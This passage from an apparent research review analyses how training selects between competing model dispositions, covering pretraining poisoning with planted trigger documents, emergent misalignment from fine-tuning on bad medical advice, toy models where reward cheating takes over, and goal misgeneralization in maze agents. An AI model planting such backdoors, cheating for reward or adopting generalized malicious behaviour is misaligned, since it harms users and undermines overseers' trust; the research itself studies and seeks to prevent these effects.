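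Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested whether a count of such groups can predict what a model learns. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times out of five, but in about one game in twenty the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the training games showed this switch to the hammer, so they could make it as rare as they liked before starting reinforcement learning.

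They then used the untrained gate to calculate how many successful groups to expect in each run. If one attempt has a chance q of switching at the right moment and winning, a group of N attempts contains at least one such win with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. The sum of these probabilities over all groups in a run is the expected count. Across 400 runs, the model had a 50% chance of learning to switch when the expected count was about 35, a 10% chance when it was 10, and a 90% chance when it was 80.

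The total number of attempts was a worse predictor. Runs with groups of 4 and runs with groups of 256 each used 102,400 attempts, but 9 of 10 runs learned the switch with the small groups and only 1 of 10 with the large ones. The runs with large groups covered 400 problems, and the lock had changed in only about 20 of those. When the experimenters showed the same 400 problems eight times each, all ten runs learned the switch.

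As an illustration, if the same threshold applied to the GRPO example, a motivation at p = 0.01 would need about 3,500 updates to get 35 useful groups. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say their threshold is specific to their games and training recipe, and lower learning rates or plain SGD raised it two- or threefold. They repeated the main tests under twelve changes to the recipe, with models of up to 85 million parameters, and the count of groups was the best predictor every time. It is not yet known whether the count works for large pretrained models.

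### Behaviours the model never tries

In the gate model, p can approach zero but never reach it, so a better motivation always wins eventually. Real training, however, samples a finite number of responses. When the training games showed the hammer in 1 of 232 relevant decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned to use it. Training made the switch even rarer because the key kept earning rewards. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned it, almost exactly as the count predicted, so a behaviour that looks undiscoverable may just need a longer run. Rad and colleagues note, though, that under their equations a model at exactly zero probability stays stuck, because there is nothing to amplify.

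The model doesn't have to try the better behaviour on every task to learn it there. In one run it never used the hammer on one type of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failures. Switching looks much more like one shared habit than nine separate ones, since of 210 runs with varying rarity, 138 learned the switch on none of the nine types of obstacle, 53 on all nine, and only 19 on some of them.

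A motivation that applies to many tasks can therefore receive effective updates from all of them, while a narrow habit receives them only from its own task. *Physics of RL* includes this effect in its toy model by letting an update in one environment carry over to similar ones. If reasoning about reward starts with an advantage in skill and transfers at least as well as task-specific skills do, training on enough different environments makes it dominant even from a low starting probability. The number of environments required rises as a power of how rare the reasoning was at the start. So far, these results have been shown only for the model's equations.

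Transfer can also harm performance on inputs that never appear in training. Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, with about equal probability. Each question was labeled A or B. Alice answered the A questions correctly and refused the B questions, and Bob did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on A questions alone raised the probability of Alice to nearly 1. Accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and accuracy on B fell from 40 percent to zero, although the questions were the same apart from the label. Bob's ability to answer B questions earned no reward because training included none of them. The reward gap on A was about 0.6, which takes only a few responses to detect according to the formula for n. The experimenters deliberately built in the two characters, so the result shows that selection can work this way but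 not how often it does.

### When both candidates beat a third

Early in training, most responses may come from neither motivation, which changes how the two compete. With three or more options, each with its own logit, an option's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage over the current average reward, so a common option gains faster than a rare one that is equally good.

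Suppose A earns a reward of 0.601 and produces 10 percent of responses, B earns 0.600 and produces 40 percent, and the remaining half are clumsy attempts that earn 0.2. The average reward is 0.400, so A's logit rises by about 0.020η per update and B's by 0.080η. B's lead over A grows even though A is better, and the difference between their updates is more than 100 times the largest that a reward gap of 0.001 could produce by itself. The gap between A and B starts to determine which one gains on the other only after the clumsy attempts have nearly disappeared, and by then A may be very rare.

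Barzdukas and colleagues prove that with exact gradients and unlimited time, the highest-reward options still take over completely. If several tie for the highest reward, whichever starts ahead keeps increasing its lead over the others. In *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, the research group Geodesic looked at what happens before that limit. Their model can attempt a task honestly for an average reward of 0.8 or cheat for a reward of 1. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model learns the honest approach first and moves to cheating only under prolonged training. When the gradients came from small samples, some runs that should have been safe happened to cheat early and then kept cheating.

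This advantage for whatever is already common depends on the algorithm. Rad and colleagues give equations for a version that penalizes moving far from the current policy. In these equations, the log-odds of A over B change in proportion to the reward gap alone, so head starts persist but don't grow. To calculate the number of effective updates, we therefore need to know the data, the sampling probabilities, and how the algorithm turns them into a step.

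Sampling noise matters most when the candidates are tied. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a small simulation of GRPO with three equally correct answers. Even when all three started with the same probability, one got ahead by chance and training collapsed onto it. The model effectively stopped sampling the other two, so they could not recover.

### What population genetics adds

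Biologists have a theory for this kind of contest. When a new variant of a gene appears, it may spread because it helps its carriers to reproduce, or through random drift, since some individuals happen to leave more offspring than others. It eventually either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it. Motoo Kimura worked out the probability of fixation. In the form given in *Selection on metabolic pathway function in the presence of mutation-selection-drift balance*, for organisms with one copy of each gene, it is

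(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here p is the variant's starting frequency, s is its proportional advantage in reproduction, and N is the effective population size, the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random drift. If s is zero, the probability is p, so a single new copy has a chance of 1/N.

In a population of N = 10,000, a neutral variant that starts as a single copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching fixation. An advantage of s = 0.00001 raises this only to about 1.1 in 10,000, while an advantage of 0.001 raises it to about 20 in 10,000. If the variant instead starts in half the population, its chance of fixation is 52.5 percent with the smaller advantage and 99.995 percent with the larger. Selection is weak when s is well below 1/N, which *Noise-induced stabilization and fixation in fluctuating environment* writes as N|s| ≪ 1. Tomoko Ohta built her nearly neutral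 theory of evolution on this balance between selection and drift.

This rule is useful for slack because it compares a small advantage with the noise over the whole contest instead of within one generation. The gate has a close equivalent. Drift and noise variance both contain the factor p(1 − p), so their ratio doesn't depend on the gate's position. Kimura's formula then gives the chance that z reaches an upper limit before a lower one, with its p replaced by the distance of z from the lower limit, 1 by the distance between the limits, and 2Ns by 2BΔ/(ησ²). The batch size divided by the learning rate therefore corresponds to population size, and is the inverse of the ratio that sets the effective temperature.

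For the running example, starting at p = 0.5:

| Gate learning rate η | Updates to reach p = 0.99 on drift alone | Chance of reaching p = 0.99 before p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108,000 | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 10,800 | 98% |
| 50 | 2,200 | 68% |

A fast gate settles within a few thousand updates but selects the wrong motivation about a third of the time. Slowing the gate means it almost always selects the better motivation, but this requires a very long run.

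Rad and colleagues make the same comparison for reinforcement learning, likening the average effect of GRPO to natural selection and the error from sampling a finite number of responses to genetic drift. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models minibatch updates with a version of the Wright–Fisher process, a standard description of genetic drift. Its version of GRPO has no built-in preference among equally correct solutions, but batch noise alone eventually eliminates all but one or a few.

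SGD differs from biological evolution in several ways. A batch of 1,024 responses isn't equivalent to a population of 1,024 organisms, because the model carries forward what it learned from every earlier batch, and η controls how much the newest one counts. A rare motivation also spreads more slowly than a rare gene. A gene's expected change in frequency per generation is about sp(1 − p), while the gate's expected change per update is ηΔp²(1 − p)². At p = 0.01, the extra factor of p(1 − p) slows the change about a hundredfold.

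The more serious difference is that a population contains separate organisms, whereas SGD adjusts one set of parameters that both motivations share. An update that makes the coin-seeker better at climbing probably improves the gold-seeker too. It may also shift the gate toward one of them, if the parameters it changes happen to affect the gate. The gate model rules this out by assuming that training can move only z. In a real network, tasks on which the candidates behave identically could still move the gate through shared parameters, either randomly or steadily in one direction.

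### Counting documents in pretraining

Pretraining experiments can directly test whether the number of informative examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents in the training text of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models an unwanted response to a particular cue. Without the cue, they were meant to behave normally.

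The count is the number of planted documents the model has seen, and the share is their tokens divided by all the training tokens. With 250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens, the planted text came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the data for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest. The largest model saw over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, yet models of every size learned the behaviour from 250 documents, and 100 were not enough. Larger models may learn more from each example, which could have hidden some effect of dilution. To check this, the experimenters also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and the results were similar for the same number of planted documents.

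The gate model predicts this pattern. Ordinary text doesn't contain the cue, so the model assigns it the same probability with or without the planted behaviour, and the text's gradient on the gate is zero. Adding more ordinary text makes the run longer but adds no effective updates.

Pretraining also lacks the second condition, because the text demonstrates the behaviour and the model needn't try it first. If only motivation A could have produced a document, the document raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p, which is nearly at its maximum when A is rare. With one informative example per update, raising p from 0.01 to 0.5 would take about 5.6/η such documents in pretraining, but about 108/η informative tasks in reinforcement learning, even if A earned a full point more than B on each task. A rare motivation can therefore become common much faster through demonstrations than through rewards,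 so a count of effective updates should weight the two stages differently.

Two findings don't fit the simple gate model. When Souly and colleagues packed many planted documents into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of sequential gradient steps on planted documents. Under the simple gate model, two documents in a batch have twice the effect of one, so spreading them out shouldn't help much. In the experiments with keys and hammers, a second win within a group likewise added little to the first. Both results suggest counting separate occasions for learning rather than the total number of informative examples.

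A follow-up with a model of 6.9 billion parameters also found that, once the planted documents stopped, further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the behaviour. The rate depended on how the planted documents had been arranged. Enough updates on data that seem irrelevant to a pair of candidates can evidently still shift the balance between them.

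## A measured case: narrow and general bad advice

The three measures are easier to judge on a real pair of dispositions that fit the same data. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied such a pair in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* by fine-tuning a language model on bad medical advice. A model can fit this data by giving bad advice only about medicine, or by becoming malicious in general. Models usually become malicious in general, a result known as emergent misalignment, which experts surveyed in advance failed to predict.

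### Making a narrow model

GPT-4o generated harmless medical questions, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. Soligo and colleagues then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter chat model from the Qwen family on 6,000 of the wrong answers. To measure general misalignment, they asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions and had another language model score the answers.

The researchers first tried to train a narrow model by mixing the bad medical advice with good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. When good advice outnumbered bad by about twelve to one, the general misalignment disappeared, but the model also rarely gave bad medical advice.

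They succeeded by penalizing changes in the model's behaviour outside medicine. The penalty used the KL divergence, the same measure that Scherlis and Belrose used to compare networks' predictions. For two probability distributions P and Q over the next token, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all possible tokens x. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as P gives more probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. Suppose the original model gives "safe" a probability of 90 percent and "risky" 10 percent. A fine-tuned model that gives each 50 percent has a divergence of 0.51 nats from the original, compared with 0.0005 nats for one that gives them 89 and 11 percent.

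Training then minimized

loss on bad medical advice + λ × divergence on other subjects

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the second term, GPT-4o turned each medical example into a closely parallel one in another field, such as finance, with both a good and a bad answer.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
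| Bad medical advice diluted about 12 to 1 | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | up to 65% | 0% |

A model can score 0 percent and still have learned general misalignment. Some models trained with a weaker penalty also scored 0 percent, but multiplying their learned parameter changes by a constant brought the general misalignment back. Soligo and colleagues therefore compared only narrow models trained with a strong penalty, in which this scaling did not bring it back.

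Measured misalignment also depends on how the questions are worded. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. On the standard questions, misalignment stayed below 0.4 percent even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code. But a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22 percent of the time when a prompt told it to put its answer in a Python string, as a coding task might. They didn't test a KL penalty, so we don't know whether the narrow medical model has a similar trigger.

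### Loss at different norms

Soligo and colleagues trained three pairs of narrow and general models. In one pair, training changed only a steering vector, a list of 5,120 numbers added to the model's internal activations. The other two pairs used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the original weights and add the product of two thin matrices to them. The adapters had rank 1 in one pair and rank 32 in the other. All the changes were at layer 24 of 48.

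To compare losses fairly, the researchers scaled each learned change to a range of lengths, or norms, and measured the loss on the medical training data at each one. The general solutions reached a low loss at a smaller norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, and in all three pairs that loss was still higher than the general solution's lowest, so rescaling didn't remove the gap.

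The difference in norm also affects volume if we centre the distribution on the starting model, as we should for later stages of training. If this distribution is a bell curve with standard deviation s in every direction, its density at distance r from the starting model is proportional to exp(−r²/2s²). A solution 10 percent farther away has an exponent 21 percent larger in magnitude, which can make its density vastly lower when there are thousands of dimensions.

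### Robustness to noise

The second comparison added random noise to each solution:

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

Here x is the learned change and y is noise at right angles to it. If y has the same length as x, the formula rotates x without lengthening it, and ε = 0.1 rotates it by about 6 degrees. The narrow solution's loss rose more than the general solution's at every noise level and in all three pairs.

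This is a rough proxy for basin volume, since a slower rise in loss suggests a wider basin, but it can mislead in two ways. First, the rise in loss under random noise depends on the average curvature, while volume depends on the product of the curvatures. A bowl with curvatures of 1 and 1 has the same average as one with curvatures of 1.99 and 0.01, but the second has about seven times the volume. Second, the noise scales with the length of x. If the narrow solution is 20 percent longer, the same ε moves it 20 percent farther, which raises the loss 44 percent more even if the two bowls have the same shape. Some of the narrow solution's apparent fragility could therefore come from its greater length.

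### Training on without the penalty

Soligo and colleagues then removed the penalty from the narrow models and continued training on the medical data. Both the steering vector and the adapters moved to the general solution, and the models became generally misaligned.

In terms of effective updates, the medical examples did distinguish the two dispositions, even though both give bad medical advice. They differed slightly in how well they predicted the training answers, and that was enough to move the model. The result also suggests that no high barrier separated the two solutions. The narrow model wasn't in a valley of its own on the medical loss. It was on a slope, and the penalty had been holding it there. (Adding the penalty to a generally misaligned model eventually made it narrow, which is less surprising because the penalty is such a strong push.)

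For a given norm, the general solution also changed the model's predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow solution did, which may help explain the speed of the shift. In the gate model, influence shifts faster when small parameter changes have a large effect on the gate. General misalignment may be a direction in which a short step changes behaviour a lot, so training reaches it early.

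Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports evidence that fits this explanation better than one based on flatness. Nadaf took a set of weight directions from the updates of several misaligned models and measured how sharply a behavioural loss curved along them in the original model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The total curvature was about seven times that of a matched random set, and none of the directions was flat. Flatness in the original model therefore seems unlikely to explain why training favours general misalignment. This doesn't contradict the noise test, which measured a different loss around models that were already fine-tuned.

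### The cost of an "is this medical?" test

A narrow model fits the medical data worse than a generally malicious one, which is strange because every training question is medical. The team tentatively suggests that a narrow model has to detect that a question is medical before it gives bad advice, and does so imperfectly, while a general model can skip this step.

Suppose whether an answer is harmful depends on a single token, and a general model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that token is −log 0.9, or 0.105. A narrow model gives the harmful token a probability of 0.9 if the question is medical and 0.01 otherwise. For a question about marathon supplements, it might assign a 95 percent probability to the question being medical and 5 percent to it being about sport. It then gives the harmful token a probability of 0.8555, so its loss is 0.156, about 0.05 higher than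 the general model's.

Rare mistakes can raise the average loss as much as mild doubt does. If the test is always certain but wrong on one medical question in a hundred, the loss on that question is 4.6, which raises the average to 0.150 even though the model behaves perfectly on the other 99.

One objection is that language models are very good at recognising medical questions, and a narrow model could treat every doubtful case as medical. It would then give some bad advice about sport or dentistry, but this would not lead it to praise dictators. The KL penalty discourages this solution, though, because it penalises changes on neighbouring subjects as well as distant ones. If the explanation is right, a narrow model's extra loss should be concentrated on the training questions that look least medical. Breaking down the loss by question could test this.

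The contrast between narrow and general is also less sharp than it sounds. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, fine-tuned several models on harmful data and tested them on 822 varied prompts. They measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal activations. Answers became less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. A "generally" misaligned model therefore already has something like a soft test for whether a prompt is close to its training subject. Training may determine how quickly the bad behaviour fades with distance, rather than whether the model has a test at all.

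The form of the learned change might also favour the general solution. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, so any "if medical" condition has to come from the rest of the network. A larger adapter could more easily learn the condition itself. But *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* reports significant misalignment even with high-rank adapters. Those experiments were rather noisy, but limited capacity is probably not the whole explanation.

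### Whether the penalty made the narrow model worse

The narrow model was trained to minimize both the medical loss and a penalty, while the general model was trained on the medical loss alone. If θ* minimizes the medical loss, no penalized solution can have a lower one, and a penalty that changes the solution will usually raise it. So we should expect some gap whichever disposition is naturally better, and the measured gap may partly reflect a poor method of training a narrow model.

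The penalty was strong. For the steering vector, the best narrow model used a λ of one million. At that setting, if the divergence is averaged over tokens, lowering the probability of "safe" from 90 to 89 percent would add about 540 to the loss, far more than the medical answers could contribute.

Other experiments show that a KL penalty can weaken the narrow behaviour it is meant to preserve. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Without a defence, it gave misaligned answers to 51.7 percent of medical questions and 19.8 percent of general ones. A KL penalty cut the general rate to 1.6 percent, but also the medical rate to 35.8 percent. Adding 5 percent of carefully chosen harmless examples instead gave rates of 1.5 percent on general questions and 52.4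 percent on medical ones.

They chose examples on which other misaligned models had a much higher loss than the aligned model. These examples best separate the two dispositions, so each should add more to the count of effective updates. The same number of randomly chosen examples lowered general misalignment only to 4.4 percent.

This is evidence that there may be a better narrow solution than a KL penalty can find, but it doesn't directly test Soligo and colleagues' method. Kaczér and colleagues applied their penalty to the medical data, where it directly opposed the bad advice. They also measured answers instead of training loss, and ran each setting only once.

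*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a similar tradeoff when one model learned from another's outputs. Stronger KL penalties cut misalignment from about 30 percent to under 4 percent but lowered task accuracy by up to 12.3 percentage points. A different method, which penalized movement along one monitored direction only when it left a tolerated range, cut misalignment to about 6 percent with no loss of accuracy. However, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of preventing unwanted generalization and found a consistent tradeoff between capability and alignment. A simple KL penalty on alignment data did better than more sophisticated methods, so the tradeoff may not be specific to KL penalties.

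Continued training without the penalty partly answers the objection, because the model could have moved to a better narrow solution but moved to the general one instead. However, this shows only where training leads from the narrow solutions that the penalty produced. Repeating the test with a narrow model made from selected examples would show whether it also moves to the general solution.

### Other schedules and other datasets

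A different learning-rate schedule might lead to a narrow solution that ordinary training misses. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with 29 schedules, including smooth decays, decays with restarts, and learning rates that cycled up and down. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss was also better aligned.

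With 24 evaluation questions, the biggest such advantage was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. With 200 or more questions, it shrank to between 1 and 5 points, so most of the apparent advantage was probably sampling error. Runs that fitted the financial data better were generally more misaligned. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84.

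The two-valley formula predicts a result like this if the general solution has both the lower loss and the wider basin, because then no temperature favours the narrow one. But the runs lasted only about 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may not have found meaningfully different minima. The correlation may only mean that some runs had learned more of the data than others. Because no run produced a narrow model, the study can't show what loss such a model would have had.

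In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first phase made the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 safe examples seemed to reverse this, and the model then resisted further attempts to misalign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid and lasting recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again.

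Their length result casts more doubt on claims about recovery than on the existence of emergent misalignment, since they reproduced the latter. But the same problem could affect any measure based on continued training, because a surface feature such as length can change how far a few updates appear to move a disposition. Soligo and colleagues reduced this risk by making their non-medical examples structurally similar to the medical ones. Format can matter too. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by about half on average.

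### Why the case cannot rank the measures

The narrow and general dispositions both gave the bad medical advice the training data called for, but without the penalty, training left little slack for the narrow one. A forecaster who compared only their behaviour on medical questions would have missed this difference, because a disposition can fit the training data even when training has little room for it.

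The loss gap, the noise test and continued training all favoured the general disposition, so the outcome supports each measure equally. Ranking the measures would require a pair of candidates on which they disagree, such as one where the candidate with the lower loss has the smaller basin. The measures also overlap, since a larger norm can make a solution look more fragile, and the drift after removing the penalty follows the slope of the same medical loss that defines the gap. All three pairs came from one base model and one dataset, and Soligo and colleagues say they haven't validated their metrics for prediction.

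Their failed attempts at mixing data come closest to a conflict between the measures. When five-sixths of the data is good advice on other subjects, a model that gives bad advice everywhere should have a much higher loss than a narrow one. Training still produced general misalignment, which counts against the loss gap as a predictor unless the model learned something in between, such as giving good advice on the subjects in the mixture and misbehaving elsewhere, as Dubiński and colleagues found with other mixtures. That disposition could fit the mixed data as well as the narrow one does. Researchers could test this by training a narrow model with the penalty and comparing its loss on the mixture with the loss of the model trained on mixed data.

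## A measured case: reaching the corner or reaching the cheese

Experimenters can set the gap between two dispositions in a small enough game, which they could not do in the medical-advice experiments. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was in the top-left corner more often than chance. "Go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" then both earn a good deal of reward, and the difference in reward depends on how often the cheese is somewhere else.

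The mouse starts in a random cell of an open 11-by-11 grid. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α and in the corner otherwise. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese on move T earns γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so shorter paths earn more.

The best corner-seeking mouse takes a shortest path to the corner and picks up any cheese that lies on such a path. When the cheese is in a random cell, the mouse gets it about 29 percent of the time and otherwise earns nothing. Averaged over all positions with γ = 0.98, it earns about 0.62α less than a mouse that always goes to the cheese. At α = 0.6 the gap is about 0.37. The gap would shrink to the 0.001 of the running example only if the cheese left its usual corner in about one episode in 620.

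### Replacing loss with regret

The free-energy formula, which weighs a model's loss against its local learning coefficient λ, doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues therefore replace the loss with regret, the shortfall from the best achievable average reward. After n episodes, a policy with parameters w and regret G(w) gets a weight proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nG(w)). Because an earlier version of the policy collected each episode, they correct the episode's shortfall by multiplying it by the probability that the new policy would take the same actions, divided by the probability under the old one. The average of these corrected shortfalls is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's regret.

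They prove that for large n the free energy again has the form

nG + λ log n

so a policy with more regret can be more probable if its λ is low enough. Suppose moving from a simple policy to a better but more complex one lowers the regret by δG and raises λ by δλ. The better policy becomes more probable once n passes a critical value n*, where

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

The proof requires, roughly, that no episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. Deterministic moves guarantee this if the network can represent an optimal policy. The January version instead defined every shortfall relative to the best average reward over all starts. Even an optimal mouse can't match that average every time, because some starts are farther from the cheese. A later revision corrects the definition. The proof also assumes that the network's output varies smoothly with its parameters.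 The mouse's network uses units with a kink in their response, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it, though this may matter little in practice.

A bigger limitation is that the theorem concerns a Bayesian learner, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how that learner relates to SGD. Their working hypothesis is that when SGD jumps from one plateau to another, the Bayesian learner makes a matching switch at some n. If so, λ should rise whenever training jumps to a policy with less regret. Other theories could predict the same rise, since the rise only requires that better policies are more complex and come later.

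### Three phases

Training usually passed through three phases. In phase 1, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability wherever it is, so it drifts to the corner and wastes moves bumping into walls. In phase 2 (labelled "2b" in the paper), it goes straight to the corner, passing through the cheese if possible. In phase 3, it goes straight to the cheese. Regret stayed roughly level within each phase. Between phases, regret fell sharply and the estimate of λ jumped.

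The January experiments, at α = 0.68 and γ = 0.975, gave average estimates of 31, 107 and 562 for the three phases. The revised experiments, at slightly different settings, gave 28, 126 and 329. The order of the phases stayed the same while the estimates changed, so the order is more trustworthy than the sizes.

The way the estimates are made is another reason for caution. A random walk explores the parameters around the trained network, and the estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret along the walk. An estimate of 329 means that the neighbouring policies earned on average about 0.33 less than the trained one, when the best possible average is about 0.86. That is a large loss for an estimate meant to describe the immediate surroundings of a solution. A policy that already earns little also has less room to get worse, which could hold down the estimates for the early phases. Elliott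 and colleagues ruled out a straight-line relationship between regret and their estimates, but the limit on how much worse a policy can get could still affect them.

The share α determines which phases appear. At α = 0 the mouse learns to go to the corner and ignores cheese elsewhere. At α = 1 nothing favours the corner, so the corner-seeking phases don't develop. The revised experiments used α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, 23 of 25 runs showed all three phases. When α and γ were both high, training could skip phase 2. Some of the January runs at α = 0.47 and γ = 0.99 had not reached phase 3 when training stopped after 5 billion moves.

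Elliott and colleagues also fitted the number of updates needed to get from phase 1 to phase 2:

−180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ)

The formula was never more than about 9 percent off. At γ = 0.98, raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 lengthens the wait from 850 updates to about 1,060, probably because fewer episodes then reward a direct route to the corner. Raising γ to 0.99 has a larger effect. At α = 0.6, it lengthens the wait from about 990 updates to 1,740. A wasted move reduces the reward by about 2 percent at γ = 0.98 but only 1 percent at 0.99, so raising γ halves the difference in reward between a slow route and a direct one.

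The gate model predicts a longer wait for a smaller gap because its drift is proportional to the gap. But the critical value n* also grows as the gap shrinks, so the fit can't separate effective updates from the regret version of basin volume.

Counting only episodes with the cheese in the corner comes closer to isolating volume, because phases 2 and 3 both have zero regret on those episodes. The January paper's average estimates of λ on them were 103 for phase 2 and 246 for phase 3, but the standard deviations were 34 and 149. That paper presented this as a notable success. The revision says only that the transition is often visible and that the estimates vary much more than usual.

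If the difference is real, volume favours going to the corner when the cheese is always there. Mice trained under that condition (α = 0) do learn to go to the corner. The loss gap and the count of separating updates are both zero in that case, so neither could have predicted this result. However, mice also learn corner-seeking first, and they may keep it because it is the first policy that works.

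### Why the mouse keeps going to the corner

Each update uses about 9,600 episodes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 0.5 and the standard error of a batch average is at most 0.0051. At α = 0.6, the gap between the corner-seeker and the cheese-seeker is therefore at least 73 standard errors. Simply comparing this gap with minibatch noise would lead us to expect almost no slack, yet the mouse needed about 990 updates just to reach phase 2. At α = 0.47 and γ = 0.99, the gap is about 0.31, and some runs never reached the cheese-seeking policy.

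If n is the number of episodes seen, the predicted critical value n* is also far too low. The revised estimates give a δλ of about 203, so with a δG of 0.37 the switch to phase 3 should come after about 4,600 episodes, less than half of one update. It actually took more than 990 updates, or 9.5 million episodes. Multiplying n by a constant of 1/2,000 or less would fix this, and the theory allows such a constant but doesn't determine its value. The units of reward are also arbitrary. Doubling every reward would roughly halve n* but barely affect training, because the experiment used Adam, which rescales the gradient.

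Effective updates offer a better explanation. The training algorithm, a basic policy-gradient method called REINFORCE, multiplies the gradient for each action by the reward that follows. In this version, an episode without reward doesn't change the policy. A phase 2 mouse almost never moves down or right, so it learns nothing from most episodes in which the cheese lies below it or to its right. At α = 0.6, each batch contains about 4,100 episodes that distinguish the two goals, but only those in which the mouse reaches the cheese by chance can push it towards phase 3. Counting these chance successes in each run and checking whether they predict when phase 3 begins would test the explanation.

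### The shares at which the learned goal changed

The earliest experiments of this kind used CoinRun, the game in which an agent learned to run right instead of collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 levels of several games for 200 million moves. Placing the CoinRun coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares helped more. They didn't test any share between 0 and 2 percent, so a smaller one might also work.

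In another game, a mouse looked for cheese placed at random within a region around the top-right corner of a maze. Even a modest region moves the cheese off the exact corner in most episodes, yet the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. This is evidence against simply counting the episodes that separate the two goals, but not against weighting each episode by the reward at stake, since a mouse that goes to the corner and then looks around loses little. A smaller spread was enough in CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. A runner that misses a coin and doesn't turn back earns nothing, so more reward may have been at stake than in the maze.

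In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share much more widely, from 0.001 to 10 percent. Their corner task, which Elliott and colleagues later simplified, takes place in a maze with walls. In a second task, the cheese usually lies on a dish, so the mouse might learn to seek the dish instead. In a third, the mouse needs keys to open chests, but only the chests earn reward. Most training levels have few keys, so a mouse that overvalues keys loses little until it meets a level with many.

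They also prove a result that effectively defines slack. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training finds some policy within ε of the best average reward. A mouse that pursues the wrong goal on every level loses at most 1 on each level that separates the goals, and nothing on the rest. If the share of separating levels is α, its average loss is at most α. So whenever α is no larger than ε, training could produce this mouse. The theorem lets us measure slack in average reward, but it doesn't predict which of the policies within ε training will choose.

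With PPO and a fixed mix of levels, the mouse still learned to seek the corner when 1 percent of levels distinguished the two goals, and to seek the cheese when about 10 percent did. Training therefore left an average loss of up to about 0.01 uncorrected, which gives a rough value for ε. In the dish task, 1 percent was enough to teach the right goal.

| Task and training method | Share of separating episodes that taught the intended goal |
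|---|---|
| CoinRun, PPO | 2%, the smallest positive share tried |
| Cheese in the corner, PPO | about 10% |
| Keys and chests, PPO | about 10% |
| Cheese on a dish, PPO | about 1% |
| Corner on an open grid, REINFORCE | some runs failed at 47% with γ = 0.99 |

The loss gap alone doesn't explain these differences. The reward for the cheese is the same in the corner and dish tasks, so equal shares should produce broadly similar gaps, but the thresholds differ about tenfold. Volume might explain this, since heading for a fixed corner doesn't require recognising any object. The algorithm evidently matters too, because a gap of at most 0.1 was enough for PPO in the maze, but a gap of 0.31 was sometimes too small for REINFORCE on the open grid.

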